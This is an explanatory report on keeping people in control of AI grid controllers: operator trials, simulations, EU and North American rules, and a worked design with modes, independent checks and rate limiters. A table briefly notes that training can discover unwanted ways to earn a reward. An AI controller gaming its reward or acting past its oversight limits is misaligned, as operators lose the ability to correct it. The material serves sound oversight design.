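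A proposed switch is much easier to check than to predict. A power-flow calculation takes seconds and can show whether the new arrangement would withstand the loss of each line. But it does not show whether the arrangement makes sense as the first step of a longer plan, because that depends on what the agent will do next. The 2020 competition's scoring also did not directly penalize switching, so it did little to favor plans that people could follow.

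The organisers later tried to address part of this in the 2021 competition by requiring agents to raise an alarm ahead of time when they expected trouble they might not be able to handle. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that this warning should keep people in the loop. It helps only if the agent is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. An agent that was confidently wrong would give no alarm, and an operator could take this to mean that all was well, as FirstEnergy's staff did when their alarm list was empty.

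### A recommender and one engineer

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested a prototype machine-learning assistant called ACAT with one person in a realistic control room (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*). ACAT used a neural network to recommend ways of dealing with problems found by contingency analysis. Because only one person took part, the results cannot show how operators in general would respond. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) appears to describe the same pilot and does not add a second participant.

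The participant was a research engineer with control-room experience who had worked for several utilities. After a training session, he dealt with seven problems on a standard test network, both with and without ACAT, and never attempted the same problem twice in one day. He could ignore ACAT's advice. He attempted three of the problems a second time without ACAT, but the times below are for his first attempt without it and his attempt with it.

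| Problem | Difficulty | Without ACAT (seconds) | With ACAT (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage in the north | Easy | 591 | 0 |
| High voltage in the west | Easy | 462 | 103 |
| Overloads after losing a line in the west | Easy | 417 | 630 |
| Overload after losing a transformer in the south | Medium | 468 | 918 |
| Risk of voltage collapse after losing a line | Medium | 605 | 721 |
| Voltage collapse after losing a transformer | Medium | 289 | 148 |
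| Possible system-wide blackout | Hard | 560 | 746 |

He was slower with ACAT on four problems and faster on three. Which condition was faster on average depends on the first problem, because he solved it from memory when using ACAT and his time was recorded as zero. With that problem included, he averaged 467 seconds with ACAT and 485 without. When it is excluded from both conditions, the averages are 544 seconds with ACAT and 467 without.

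His comments on the advice are more useful than the times. ACAT often recommended shedding load, which operators treat as a last resort, yet he solved every problem without shedding any. It did not suggest switching lines or starting idle plants. It also referred to parts of the network by number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could judge it. He said interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it.

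In most of the problems he trusted ACAT less than his written procedures, which was reasonable given the advice and is the opposite of automation bias. Operators might not stay sceptical of a better tool. Distrust is also a problem when the advice is good. After the loss of the transformer in the south, his changes to the real-time simulation received a penalty of 182 with ACAT and 369 on his first attempt without it. A lower penalty means less disturbance to the grid. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that ACAT helped him there although he did not trust it. Practice probably explains part of the difference, since the penalty fell to 285 on a repeat without ACAT.

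In the voltage-collapse problem, with ACAT available, the engineer found a plan that removed every violation in the study simulation. When he moved to the other console to carry it out, he skipped one step, switching a reactor, because he was confident that the grid did not need it, and some violations remained. A control room that tests an AI recommendation before approval would therefore also need to check that people carry out the plan as tested.

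The participant's heartbeat measurements suggested a higher mental workload with ACAT in at least three of the seven problems, although his own ratings hardly differed between conditions. ACAT dates from 2022 and was at an early stage, rated 3 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness. A newer assistant might well use substation names and avoid unnecessary load shedding. The pilot is useful for finding such faults early, but it is too small to support general claims about machine-learning advice.

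### What AI4REALNET proposes

AI4REALNET, a European research project, is developing AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. In its framework, set out by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, an assistant can support human learning by explaining its advice, letting people explore alternatives, asking them to contribute their own ideas, or showing them patterns in their past decisions. The assistant should also monitor its own behaviour for anomalies and learn from the operator's feedback.

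The framework addresses a problem with single recommendations, which people can only accept or reject. An operator who has to compare three remedies is more likely to think about the state of the grid than one who only has to press "approve". But comparing remedies takes time. At two minutes per option, three options take six of the 30 minutes that American control rooms have to restore the N-1 margin, and ten options take 20.

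The paper demonstrates the framework by applying it to an existing assistant, but does not test how people perform. A useful trial would give control-room operators the same overloads with one recommendation, with several options and with no assistant. Some of the advice should be bad. The trial would then have to test operators with the assistant removed, because a tool meant to help people learn should leave them better able to work without it.

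### RAND's simulations of many AI users

An assistant that works well in one company could still cause trouble when many companies use one. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated this at RAND, an American research organisation, in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. According to RAND's popular summary, grid performance slipped as more "grid operators" gained AI. In the working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, these operators are power producers and companies that buy power for groups of customers, not control-room staff or the companies that run the network.

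Each simulated company acts to improve its own result. Producers try to keep costs down, buyers gain from consuming more, and everyone pays a penalty if total production and consumption do not match. At each step, the model picks one company at random and lets it change its plans while the others keep theirs, though a communication failure can prevent the change.

The company usually picks a good option but sometimes picks a poor one. If u(a) is its payoff from option a, the probability of choosing that option is:

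Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(T × u(b)) over all available options b

Tapia and colleagues tested four possible benefits of AI separately: a wider choice of options, more frequent decisions, fewer communication failures and a higher T, which makes the best option more likely to be chosen. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each number of AI users.

Only the wider choice of options caused the decline. In the test of wider choice, companies with AI could consider every option, while the others could consider only those close to their current plans. The grid tended towards its best overall result when few companies used AI, but when many did, more runs fell to a much lower level and stayed there.

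A wider choice can do harm because it includes more wrong options. If the best option has a weight of 1 and every other option has a weight of 0.001, the chance of missing the best one is 0.9 per cent with ten options and 50 per cent with 1,000. The real model gives worse options lower weights, so its numbers differ, but a wide choice also allows larger mistakes. A company without AI could make only a small change, which the next company could usually correct.

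In the model, the companies without AI cannot make a change large enough to repair the damage, and the next company to act may be of the wrong type to help. The result therefore concerns large moves and weak coordination. No company in the model tries to understand another, so the result offers no evidence about human confusion, although the popular account says that companies without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves.

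The finding also depends on doubtful assumptions about AI. The main tests changed one ability at a time, so they do not show whether a program that considers more options and also chooses better among them would do the same harm. In the original model, published by others in 2020, every company could already consider every option. Tapia and colleagues created the difference by restricting the companies without AI, so the finding could equally mean that restricting everyone's moves keeps this game stable. They also could not fully reproduce the original results, and their model leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures.

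Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, or keeping AI away from critical positions. The simulations support the narrower measure of limiting how far one decision can move the system. The simulations did not include a human supervisor, so they cannot show whether one would help.

### What learning changes

Much of what could go wrong with a learned controller has already gone wrong with ordinary automation. A learned controller can receive a false measurement, as the Florida turbine did, stop without alerting anyone, as FirstEnergy's alarm program did, or have modes that people misunderstand. Some of these problems take a different form in a learned controller.

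| Problem | With ordinary automation | With a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviour | Nobody told the control room about a setting | There may be no single setting to report |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Engineers did not write a rule for the case | The controller responds anyway, extending patterns from its training |
| Updates | Someone changes a known rule or limit | Retraining can change responses across many situations |
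| Wrong objective | A rule serves a purpose that does not suit the grid | Training can discover unwanted ways to earn the reward |

Once AEMO knew about the limit on voltage dips in South Australia's wind turbines, the owners could describe it in a sentence and change it. A neural network might produce the same behaviour through thousands of numbers, no single one of which represents the rule "disconnect after the second dip". Engineers could find the behaviour only by testing the right sequence of faults.

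Unlike AEMO, which had only incomplete models of the wind farms, a grid operator that owns an AI controller can test it on thousands of recorded and invented situations before using it. If engineers stop the controller's learning before they install it and remove any randomness from its choices, it will also give the same response to the same input every time. Such tests are easy to run, but they cover only the situations that somebody recorded or thought to include.

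Retraining an agent can undo part of this work. Suppose that a new version scores better on average but chooses a different action in 800 of 10,000 test situations. An operator who had learned to predict the old version would now be wrong in up to 8 per cent of them. The display might show the same mode as before, so this would be mode confusion even though the mode had not changed. The operators most familiar with the old version would be the most exposed.

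The effect on operators' skill depends more on which task a controller takes over than on whether the controller learns. In France, model predictive control, which does not learn, has already taken over some cuts to renewable output. Machine learning could extend automation to the choice of switching actions, one of the tasks that still keep operators in practice. Marot and colleagues wanted an assistant that would strengthen operators' skills, and called for regular manual problem-solving. They also hoped the assistant would let the grid use at least twice as much flexibility as today. If an assistant helps a control room go from ten switching actions a day to 20, the staff's old skills will not be enough when it fails. The staff will have to do twice as much work by hand, or run the grid more cautiously and at a higher cost.

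## What rules and official guidance require

Most official documents on keeping people skilled and alert around AI only give advice, which grid operators can ignore without penalty. The European Union has binding rules on human oversight of AI, but the main ones do not apply until December 2027. Control rooms and power plants must already follow rules on training and on reporting control modes, but those rules predate AI controllers.

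### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises companies that run critical infrastructure. It covers AI in the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes in power grids, waterworks and factories. According to its disclaimer, all actions taken under it are voluntary.

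The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may overlook safety-critical information that the AI has missed. These risks are usually called deskilling and automation bias. The guidance shows that governments take them seriously, but it includes no measurements of how large they are.

Their main advice on control is to limit how far AI acts on equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. Where an AI system acts, they suggest using safety thresholds or independent sensors to bring a person in when something looks wrong. For instance, a grid operator might let an AI controller adjust voltage freely between 390 and 410 kV and require approval outside that band.

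A threshold like this helps only if the person has time to act. In Spain in 2025, the first transformer disconnected 57 seconds after the voltage began its final rise, so a request for approval could have used up most of that time. For fast problems, the guidance's advice on failsafes is more useful. It recommends returning the process to conventional automation or manual control when the AI's performance falls below set thresholds. Conventional voltage control can take over within seconds, faster than a person generally can.

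The guidance lists training among the benefits of human oversight, on the grounds that oversight keeps people prepared for an emergency. It is plausible that oversight preserves manual skill when operators work out each decision before looking at the software's answer, but doubtful when they mostly watch and approve, the situation Bainbridge described. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as a separate voltage reading, but they don't say how often staff should practice or suggest testing whether they can still run the process by hand.

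They also advise companies to compare how often a system gives false alarms with how often real problems occur. Suppose a tool checks the grid every five minutes, or 8,640 times in a 30-day month, and one check in 1,000 involves a real problem. If the tool catches 90 per cent of real problems and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other checks, it will produce about eight correct warnings and 86 false ones that month. Its supplier could truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy, but operators would learn that most warnings are false.

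The agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". ERCOT's idea of letting such models recommend load shedding is technically compatible with this guidance, because a person would still make the decision. But the difference between recommending and deciding is small if that person has 30 seconds and no other source of advice.

### NERC's white paper

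NERC took a similar position in a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations. It said the control-room operator should have the final say and warned against arrangements that keep a human in the loop in name only. A white paper is not a reliability standard, so NERC cannot penalise a company for departing from it.

Operators can end up with the final say in name only if they lack time to study a tool's recommendations. The engineer who tested the ACAT assistant needed about nine minutes per problem with its help, excluding one he solved from memory. At that pace, one person could handle six or seven recommendations an hour. If a tool produced one every five minutes, the operator would have to approve nearly half of them without proper study, even though the company's procedures still gave the operator the final say. A better tool's recommendations might take less time to study,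 but a company would have to time its operators to find out.

Office habits can have the same effect. If operators must explain every rejection to a manager but never an approval, approving is easier.

### When a grid controller counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding in every member state. Its strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, which for grids means AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, notes that not every AI system in critical infrastructure qualifies.

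The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026) rewrote the definition. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider, usually the company that supplies the system, determines the intended purpose. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience are excluded, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

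That last condition will probably decide most arguments about grid controllers. A supplier could describe a voltage controller as a tool for cutting energy losses, which was one purpose of the prototype in Jiangsu, but that description alone would not exclude the controller if a wrong setting could endanger people. The supplier might reply that protective relays would disconnect the equipment before anyone was harmed. The amendment does not settle how directly a failure must cause the danger.

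The following classifications are plausible readings of the text. No authority has ruled on them.

| AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controller that relieves overloaded lines | Probably | Its purpose is to prevent damage and outages |
| Voltage controller meant to cut losses | Often | A wrong setting could start a cascade |
| Assistant that recommends load shedding | Arguable | The advice concerns safety, but a person decides |
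| Forecast used to schedule plants cheaply | Usually not | Most errors only cost money |

A recital in the original Act complicates the first row. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. A pressure monitor at a waterworks fits that description, but a controller that the grid cannot run without does not fit it well. A supplier could therefore argue that such a controller is not a safety component, which would exempt the systems people depend on most. That argument looks weaker since the amendment, because the new definition includes components whose failure endangers people. It is also weaker because recitals guide interpretation but are not binding.

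Suppliers can also treat a system in a listed area as not high-risk if they conclude that it poses no significant risk of harm, but they must document that assessment and register the system. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Such guidelines help companies interpret the Act but do not bind the courts.

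The Act also covers more than machine learning. The amendment's list of technologies includes AI systems based on search and optimisation, so a controller like France's NAZA isn't automatically excluded. Whether NAZA legally counts as AI depends on the Act's general definition.

### Dates, and systems already in use

The duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

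Controllers that enter service before December 2027 may be exempt from the duties for longer, because the Act will cover them only if their design changes significantly after that date. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit before that date may also continue selling others of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Many European grid operators are publicly owned, but that may not make them public authorities for this purpose.

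It is unclear what counts as a change of design in a learned controller, because retraining can change the controller's responses without changing the software's structure. If authorities treat a retrained controller as the same design, one installed in November 2027 could change its behaviour repeatedly without coming under the oversight rules. But companies will have a reason to put off useful updates if authorities treat every retraining as a significant change.

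### What falls on the supplier and on the grid operator

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

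A safe halt is harder to define for a grid than for a factory robot, which is generally safe once it stops moving. When a grid controller stops, lines, reactors and power plants stay as it last set them while demand keeps changing. That state might be safe for two hours or only two minutes, depending on the day. The supplier can provide a stop button, but the grid operator has to work out what should take over afterwards.

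Article 26 sets the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For a control-room tool, this is the grid operator. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. A grid operator that develops a controller for its own use is also the provider and has the duties of both roles.

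Neither article explicitly requires overseers to be able to do the controller's job themselves. A regulator could read that requirement into the word "competence", since an operator who cannot run the grid by hand has little practical power to switch the controller off. But a company could argue that competence means understanding the software. The logs would not be enough to establish whether operators can run the grid by hand, because under heavy automation many would go months without a manual intervention to record.

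A weaker duty already applies to all AI systems, high-risk or not. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Union softened this duty in 2026, so companies need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of understanding. An introductory course might well satisfy the duty, even though it would not teach anyone how to relieve an overload.

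### Who should counter automation bias

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output. Legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*) believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that placing this duty on providers does not match the causes of automation bias. The bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, and psychologists trace it to individuals and organisations as well as software design. A provider can improve a display but can't decide how many people are on shift or whether managers reward speed.

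The Act divides responsibility less sharply than this criticism suggests. A provider can specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and the deployer has to follow the instructions for use. The supplier of an overload assistant could therefore instruct operators to write down their own remedy before they see the software's, but it would have little commercial reason to do so because this would make its product slower to use. Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with training and authority, but it does not mention automation bias. The criticism is therefore strongest where neither the provider nor the deployer considers automation bias its responsibility.

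Laux and Ruschemeier also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it. What happened at FirstEnergy in 2003 supports their doubt about awareness. Its operators could have understood automation bias and still seen an alarm list that looked normal. The Act's definition of automation bias might not cover that case, because it refers to relying on a system's output, and FirstEnergy's operators were relying on the absence of alarms.

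Enforcement is also difficult because, to prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, an authority generally needs to know what the right decision was, and in many fields people disagree about that. The right decision is often easier to establish for grids, where a power-flow calculation can often show whether an action would have overloaded a line. A grid company can also put wrong recommendations into a simulator exercise and count how many its operators accept. Proof is harder for a switching plan whose benefit comes hours later.

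Laux and Ruschemeier propose, as a partial remedy, that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to the latest research on automation bias. Such standards could change as the evidence improves, but for now they would give grid operators little specific help, because almost none of that research took place in grid control rooms.

Legislators also considered loss of practice during drafting. The European Parliament warned in an opinion that people working with AI could miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills, and that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective. It asked for safety by design and oversight based on appropriate training. The recitals of the final Act no longer contain this warning.

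### Training and mode-reporting rules already in force

NERC's PER standards, which have been mandatory in North America for years, require control-room operators to hold a NERC certificate. Employers must list the job's real-time tasks, train operators for them, and verify at least once that each operator can perform the tasks assigned to them. Companies responsible for the network's most critical limits must also provide simulation-based emergency training.

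Europe's System Operation Guideline, which is a binding regulation despite its name, requires each transmission grid operator to train and certify its own control-room operators. Europe has no common examination, so EPRI has proposed a shared standard.

The North American requirement to verify that operators can perform each task comes closest to requiring companies to measure manual skill. But one successful check, perhaps in an operator's first year, is weak evidence of what that person can do after a decade of automation. The task list is also based on the current job. If software took over switching, a company could remove manual switching from its list and would no longer have to train or check people for it. Operators would still need some of these older skills if they had to take over manually, and the rule does not clearly protect them.

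Experience partly supports this concern. Most of the companies in FERC's 2017 study had never rehearsed a restoration without SCADA, although they worked under NERC's standards.

NERC's VAR-002 standard requires power plant operators to notify the transmission grid operator when the status of a plant's automatic voltage regulator or power system stabiliser changes, for instance when the regulator is switched from automatic to manual. These notices address the simplest kind of mode confusion, but they do not help when a setting has been in place for years without the control room knowing.

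### Which failures these rules would have caught

Several of the rules are newer than the failures, and some do not apply where the failures happened. The table is written as if the rules had applied and companies had followed them.

| Failure | Closest rule or advice | Status | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy's stalled alarm program, 2003 | NERC's later rule on monitoring alarms | Binding | Earlier discovery, if the monitor had tested real alarms |
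| FirstEnergy's lack of simulator practice, 2003 | PER standards | Binding | Better preparation, though operators still had to recognise the emergency |
| Dip limit in South Australian wind turbines, 2016 | Joint guidance on disclosure by suppliers | Voluntary | Some, if the owners had passed the information on |
| Oscillating turbine in Florida, 2019 | VAR-002 | Binding | None, because the fault was in the control of the steam valves |
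| Fixed power factor in Spain, 2025 | A rule like VAR-002 | Binding in North America | None, because the mode had not changed and the control room knew it |
| Failed backups in Chile, 2025 | Joint guidance on failsafes | Voluntary | Some, if the company had tested the backups |

The AI Act would not close the gap exposed by the South Australian case. The joint guidance advises companies to obtain details of AI features by contract and to keep control over when those features can be disabled. A grid operator can do this for software it buys, but it has no such contract with the manufacturer of somebody else's wind turbine. If a wind farm installed an AI controller that counted as high-risk, the deployer would be the wind farm's operator, and Article 14 would protect its staff's ability to oversee the controller. The grid control room, which has to cope with the controller's behaviour, would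 have no oversight role under the Act. NERC's alerts about inverters and large loads deal more directly with equipment that grid operators don't own, but they cover particular equipment and known problems.

The other large gap is in how the rules and guidance address loss of manual skill. Neither the binding rules nor the official advice calls for companies to regularly test how well operators can run the grid with the automation off, or to record how often operators do this. They also don't set a minimum amount of recent practice, whereas American aviation rules set one for airline pilots.

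## A worked design for supervising an AI grid controller

The rules leave grid operators to decide how people should supervise an AI controller. This section uses a small, hypothetical network to show what they would have to decide, from the controller's permissions to how fast it may act. Experiments support some of the measures below, though none of those experiments took place in a grid control room. Other measures rest on engineering judgement alone.

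### The network and the controller's job

A wind farm, a battery and a town share one area. Two lines connect them to the main grid, and each can carry 120 megawatts continuously. The battery can charge or discharge at 40 megawatts and stores up to 80 megawatt-hours. On a windy night the wind farm produces 190 megawatts, the town uses 30, and the other 160 leave the area, 80 on each line.

If line A fails, line B has to carry all 160 megawatts. Suppose line B can do that for two minutes before its protection disconnects it. Control-room operators could avoid the risk by never exporting more than 120 megawatts, but that would give up 40 megawatts of wind power. Over an eight-hour night, the loss would be 320 megawatt-hours, worth $16,000 at $50 per megawatt-hour. The AI controller lets the area export 160 megawatts and, if a line fails, removes the extra 40 by charging the battery or curtailing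 the wind farm (ordering it to produce less than the wind allows).

A fixed rule could do this job in such a small network. Machine learning becomes more attractive with dozens of lines and batteries, but the small network raises much the same questions about supervision, and its arithmetic is easier to follow.

### Permissions and modes

The controller has four modes.

| Mode | What the controller does | Who or what can start it |
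|---|---|---|
| Advise | Shows what it would do and sends no commands | The control-room operator |
| Trim | Makes slow changes to keep exports at or below 160 megawatts | The control-room operator |
| Relieve | Quickly cuts exports by up to 40 megawatts after a line fails | The controller, from Trim, if separate meters confirm the failure |
| Hold | Leaves the battery and wind farm at their last settings | The control-room operator or an automatic check |

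The controller acts alone in Trim and Relieve, within limits on speed and size. It needs approval to replace battery charging with a long curtailment, which costs money, and to raise exports again after a line has failed. It may never switch lines, disconnect customers or change its own limits.

When the mode changes, a tone sounds and the display shows the new mode, the reason for the change and what will happen next. After a failure it might read "RELIEVE: line A open, battery charging at 40 MW, full at 03:41". The message stays until the operator acknowledges it, and if that takes more than two minutes, the system alerts a second person. Only a person can take the controller out of Hold, because otherwise it might resume sending commands just as the operator had begun to work by hand.

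*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) reviewed 35 studies of systems that shift tasks between people and automation. According to some of them, a person who does not anticipate a switch may fail to take over because they expect the automation to cope. This risk is a reason to have few modes, but the choice of these four is a matter of judgement.

### One failure from start to finish

Suppose the battery is half full when line A fails.

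| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:40:00 | Line A fails, and line B carries 160 megawatts against a limit of 120 |
| 02:40:05 | Separate meters confirm the failure, and the controller enters Relieve |
| 02:40:40 | The battery is charging at 40 megawatts, and line B is back at 120 |
| 02:42 | The operator acknowledges the new mode |
| 02:50 | The operator approves a plan to curtail the wind farm and stop charging the battery |
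| 02:58 | The wind farm produces 150 megawatts, and the battery is idle |

The battery has room for 40 megawatt-hours, so it can charge at full power for about an hour. If nobody has approved a plan by 03:11, half an hour before the battery is full, the controller sounds a second alarm and prompts the operator to take over. If the operator still has not responded by 03:26, a conventional scheme curtails the wind farm. The wind farm then loses some income, but the line does not overload.

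By the same arithmetic, Hold is safe only for a limited time. If the operator presses stop at 02:41, the battery keeps charging, and line B will be overloaded again in an hour unless somebody curtails the wind farm first. The display therefore has to show how long the present settings will remain safe.

### Independent checks and fallback

A separate computer, with its own meters and power supply, confirms that the controller is running by checking for a fresh, correctly timed signal every few seconds. It also checks the controller's inputs by comparing the measurements with each other. Before the failure, wind production minus the town's demand is 160 megawatts, so the flows on the two lines should add up to about 160. If the controller's reading for line A sticks at 110 megawatts when the real flow is 80, the total comes to 190. The controller would cut exports by 30 megawatts unnecessarily,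 but the separate computer detects the mismatch and puts the controller in Hold.

The check needs some tolerance, because meters are imprecise and lines lose a little power. If it ignores differences below 10 megawatts, it can miss controller errors of up to about that size. If both computers use the same faulty meter, the comparison may show nothing wrong, as happened with the Florida turbine's three power calculations.

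The controller also goes into Hold if it stops responding, if its commands do not have the expected effect on the lines, or if the network is in a state that its engineers did not test, such as a nearby maintenance outage. When it can predict the problem, it should hand over early enough for a person to assess the situation.

The automatic part of the fallback is a simple device with its own meter. It cuts the wind farm's output to 150 megawatts if either line has been overloaded for a minute, which leaves another minute for the turbines to respond. The operator then manually keeps exports at or below 120 megawatts, so that a line failure requires no quick response. Official guidance also recommends a return to conventional control. This fallback wastes wind power, but a tired person can run it with one instruction to the wind farm.

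### How fast the controller may move

A controller can make a mistake that none of these checks detect. Suppose it cuts exports when it should not, and the main grid can replace a loss of M megawatts from this area and still meet the N-1 rule. If the controller cuts exports by r megawatts a minute, and a person needs T minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and stop the controller, the unwanted cut reaches r × T megawatts. That must not exceed M, so:

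r ≤ M ÷ T

If M is 60 megawatts and T is 12 minutes, the controller may move at no more than 5 megawatts a minute.

T has to be the time a slow response takes, not a typical one. If half of all responses take longer than 12 minutes, half of the undetected mistakes will grow past 60 megawatts. T also has to include any delay in the equipment. If the wind farm keeps reducing its output for a minute after the stop command, T is 13 minutes and the limit falls to 4.6 megawatts a minute.

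M changes with the state of the main grid, and controllers may have to share it. Three areas with the same software might all make the same mistake in the same storm. Each could then use only 20 of the 60 megawatts, which gives a limit of 1.7 megawatts a minute. A good alarm can make a faster controller acceptable. If operators need five of the 12 minutes to notice the problem, and an alarm reduces that to one, T falls to eight minutes and the limit for a controller with all 60 megawatts rises to 7.5 megawatts a minute.

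### When a person is too slow

This limit suits Trim, because at 5 megawatts a minute the controller can change exports by 150 megawatts in the 30 minutes that American rules allow for restoring the N-1 margin. But the limit is too low for Relieve to work. When line A fails, the controller has two minutes to remove 40 megawatts before line B disconnects too, and at 5 megawatts a minute it would remove only 10 in that time.

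To finish in time, the controller has to move at least 20 megawatts a minute. At that rate, an unwanted cut would reach 60 megawatts in three minutes, so a person who needs 12 minutes could not stop it in time. In general, if the controller has to move N megawatts within S minutes, a person can serve as the safeguard only if N ÷ S is no greater than M ÷ T. Here N ÷ S is 20 and M ÷ T is 60 ÷ 12, or 5.

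An automatic limiter, a separate device between the controller and the equipment, has to take the person's place. It applies a few fixed rules. It lets exports fall faster than 5 megawatts a minute only if its own meters show that a line has failed. It limits total cuts, fast and slow, to 60 megawatts in any 12 minutes. It also blocks any command that would raise exports above 160 megawatts with both lines in service, or above 120 with one. A false report of a line failure could still cause a sudden cut of 40 megawatts, but the main grid can replace that much.

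The operator now supervises the limits instead of each action, checking whether 60 megawatts is still the right figure tonight, whether the limiter is working and how much of the allowance the controller has used. A small study of a very different task suggests that people may also prefer this kind of work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee software that had graded 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, which left less than 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases or the software's known weaknesses.

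The limiter cannot help if the relief needed is larger than the mistake the grid can tolerate. In a larger network, the controller might have to remove 120 megawatts in two minutes, and a 60-megawatt cap would stop it halfway. The grid operator could export less in advance, or engineers could build the controller to the standards of a protective relay, with a check that stops a wrong action within seconds. At 60 megawatts a minute, a six-second check lets through 6 megawatts. People then have to supervise beforehand, through the design and the settings, as they would have had to in Spain in 2025.

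### What displays can do

The most relevant evidence on displays comes from nuclear plants. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full simulator. In two, the displays showed what automation such as interlocks and protections was doing to individual parts of the plant, and this appeared to help the crews. In the third, software carried out procedures and had its own display, and the benefit did not reappear.

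The limiter resembles the devices in the first two experiments, while an AI controller that plans a series of actions is more like the procedure software. If the comparison holds, displaying the limiter's state is a safer choice than displaying the controller's reasoning. Other research is more encouraging about displaying reasoning. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found that showing people how an automated system worked tended to help, although the results varied by task. Nine of the experiments were military, one was nuclear and none concerned a power grid.

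Designers sometimes hide automation on purpose. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers hid from pilots an automatic flight-control function that was later involved in two fatal accidents. Skraaning and his colleagues also accept that fail-safe automation might run unseen to free people's attention. In the example, the display could leave out Trim's changes of one or two megawatts, but it should always show the mode and the remaining allowance.

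Explanations carry a different risk, which is that operators may trust the automation when it is wrong. In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people who saw more of the automation's workings checked it less and decided faster. The researchers counted this as a benefit, which it is when the automation is right. But if the stuck meter on line A produces the explanation "exports at 190 MW, limit 160, cutting 30", the explanation is clear and matches the action, yet it is wrong because both rely on the same bad reading. An operator who checks less because the explanation makes sense would miss the error.

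The experiment does not show that people accepted more wrong advice for this reason. When the stakes were high, participants checked more and were better at rejecting wrong advice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a wider literature that explanations guarantee neither real understanding nor reliable intervention. A sensible precaution is to show the reading from the separate meters next to every explanation. Every operator can have the same display, because *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) found that people were no more accurate when they could choose how much to see than when the setting was fixed.

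### Taking back control for ten minutes

Short periods of manual work can make people better at monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, asked participants in a flight simulation to steer and manage fuel while automation monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, every group was poor at noticing when the automation failed. Some participants then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants who had not done the task manually.

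The sessions ended 40 minutes later, so the experiment cannot show how long the benefit would last in a 12-hour shift. It measured attention rather than long-term skill, which also needs refresher training. Johnson's review found that shifting tasks between people and automation improved the handling of failures by about 0.3 standard deviations, which is a modest gain, though the review's figures are approximate. None of its 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term.

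Those studies also found that switching control in response to someone's poor performance gave the least consistent results, and some people found it stressful. Returning the task only to people who had monitored badly did produce good results in the 1996 experiment, but a fixed period for everyone is simpler and nobody can mistake it for a punishment.

In the example, each operator could run the battery by hand for ten minutes per shift. The controller would first lower exports to 120 megawatts, so that a line failure during the exercise would not require fast action. At 5 megawatts a minute, lowering exports would take eight minutes and raising them again would take another eight. The exercise would hold back about 12 megawatt-hours, but little of that energy would be lost if the battery had room to store it.

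| Measure | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Showing the limiter's state | Simulator experiments with licensed nuclear crews |
| Showing the controller's reasons | Mixed results, mostly from military tasks |
| Ten minutes of manual control per shift | A flight-simulation experiment and a modest average effect across other studies |
| Four modes, and a person needed to leave Hold | Engineering judgement alone |
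| Separate check on signals and inputs | Engineering judgement, informed by the failures in Ohio and Florida |
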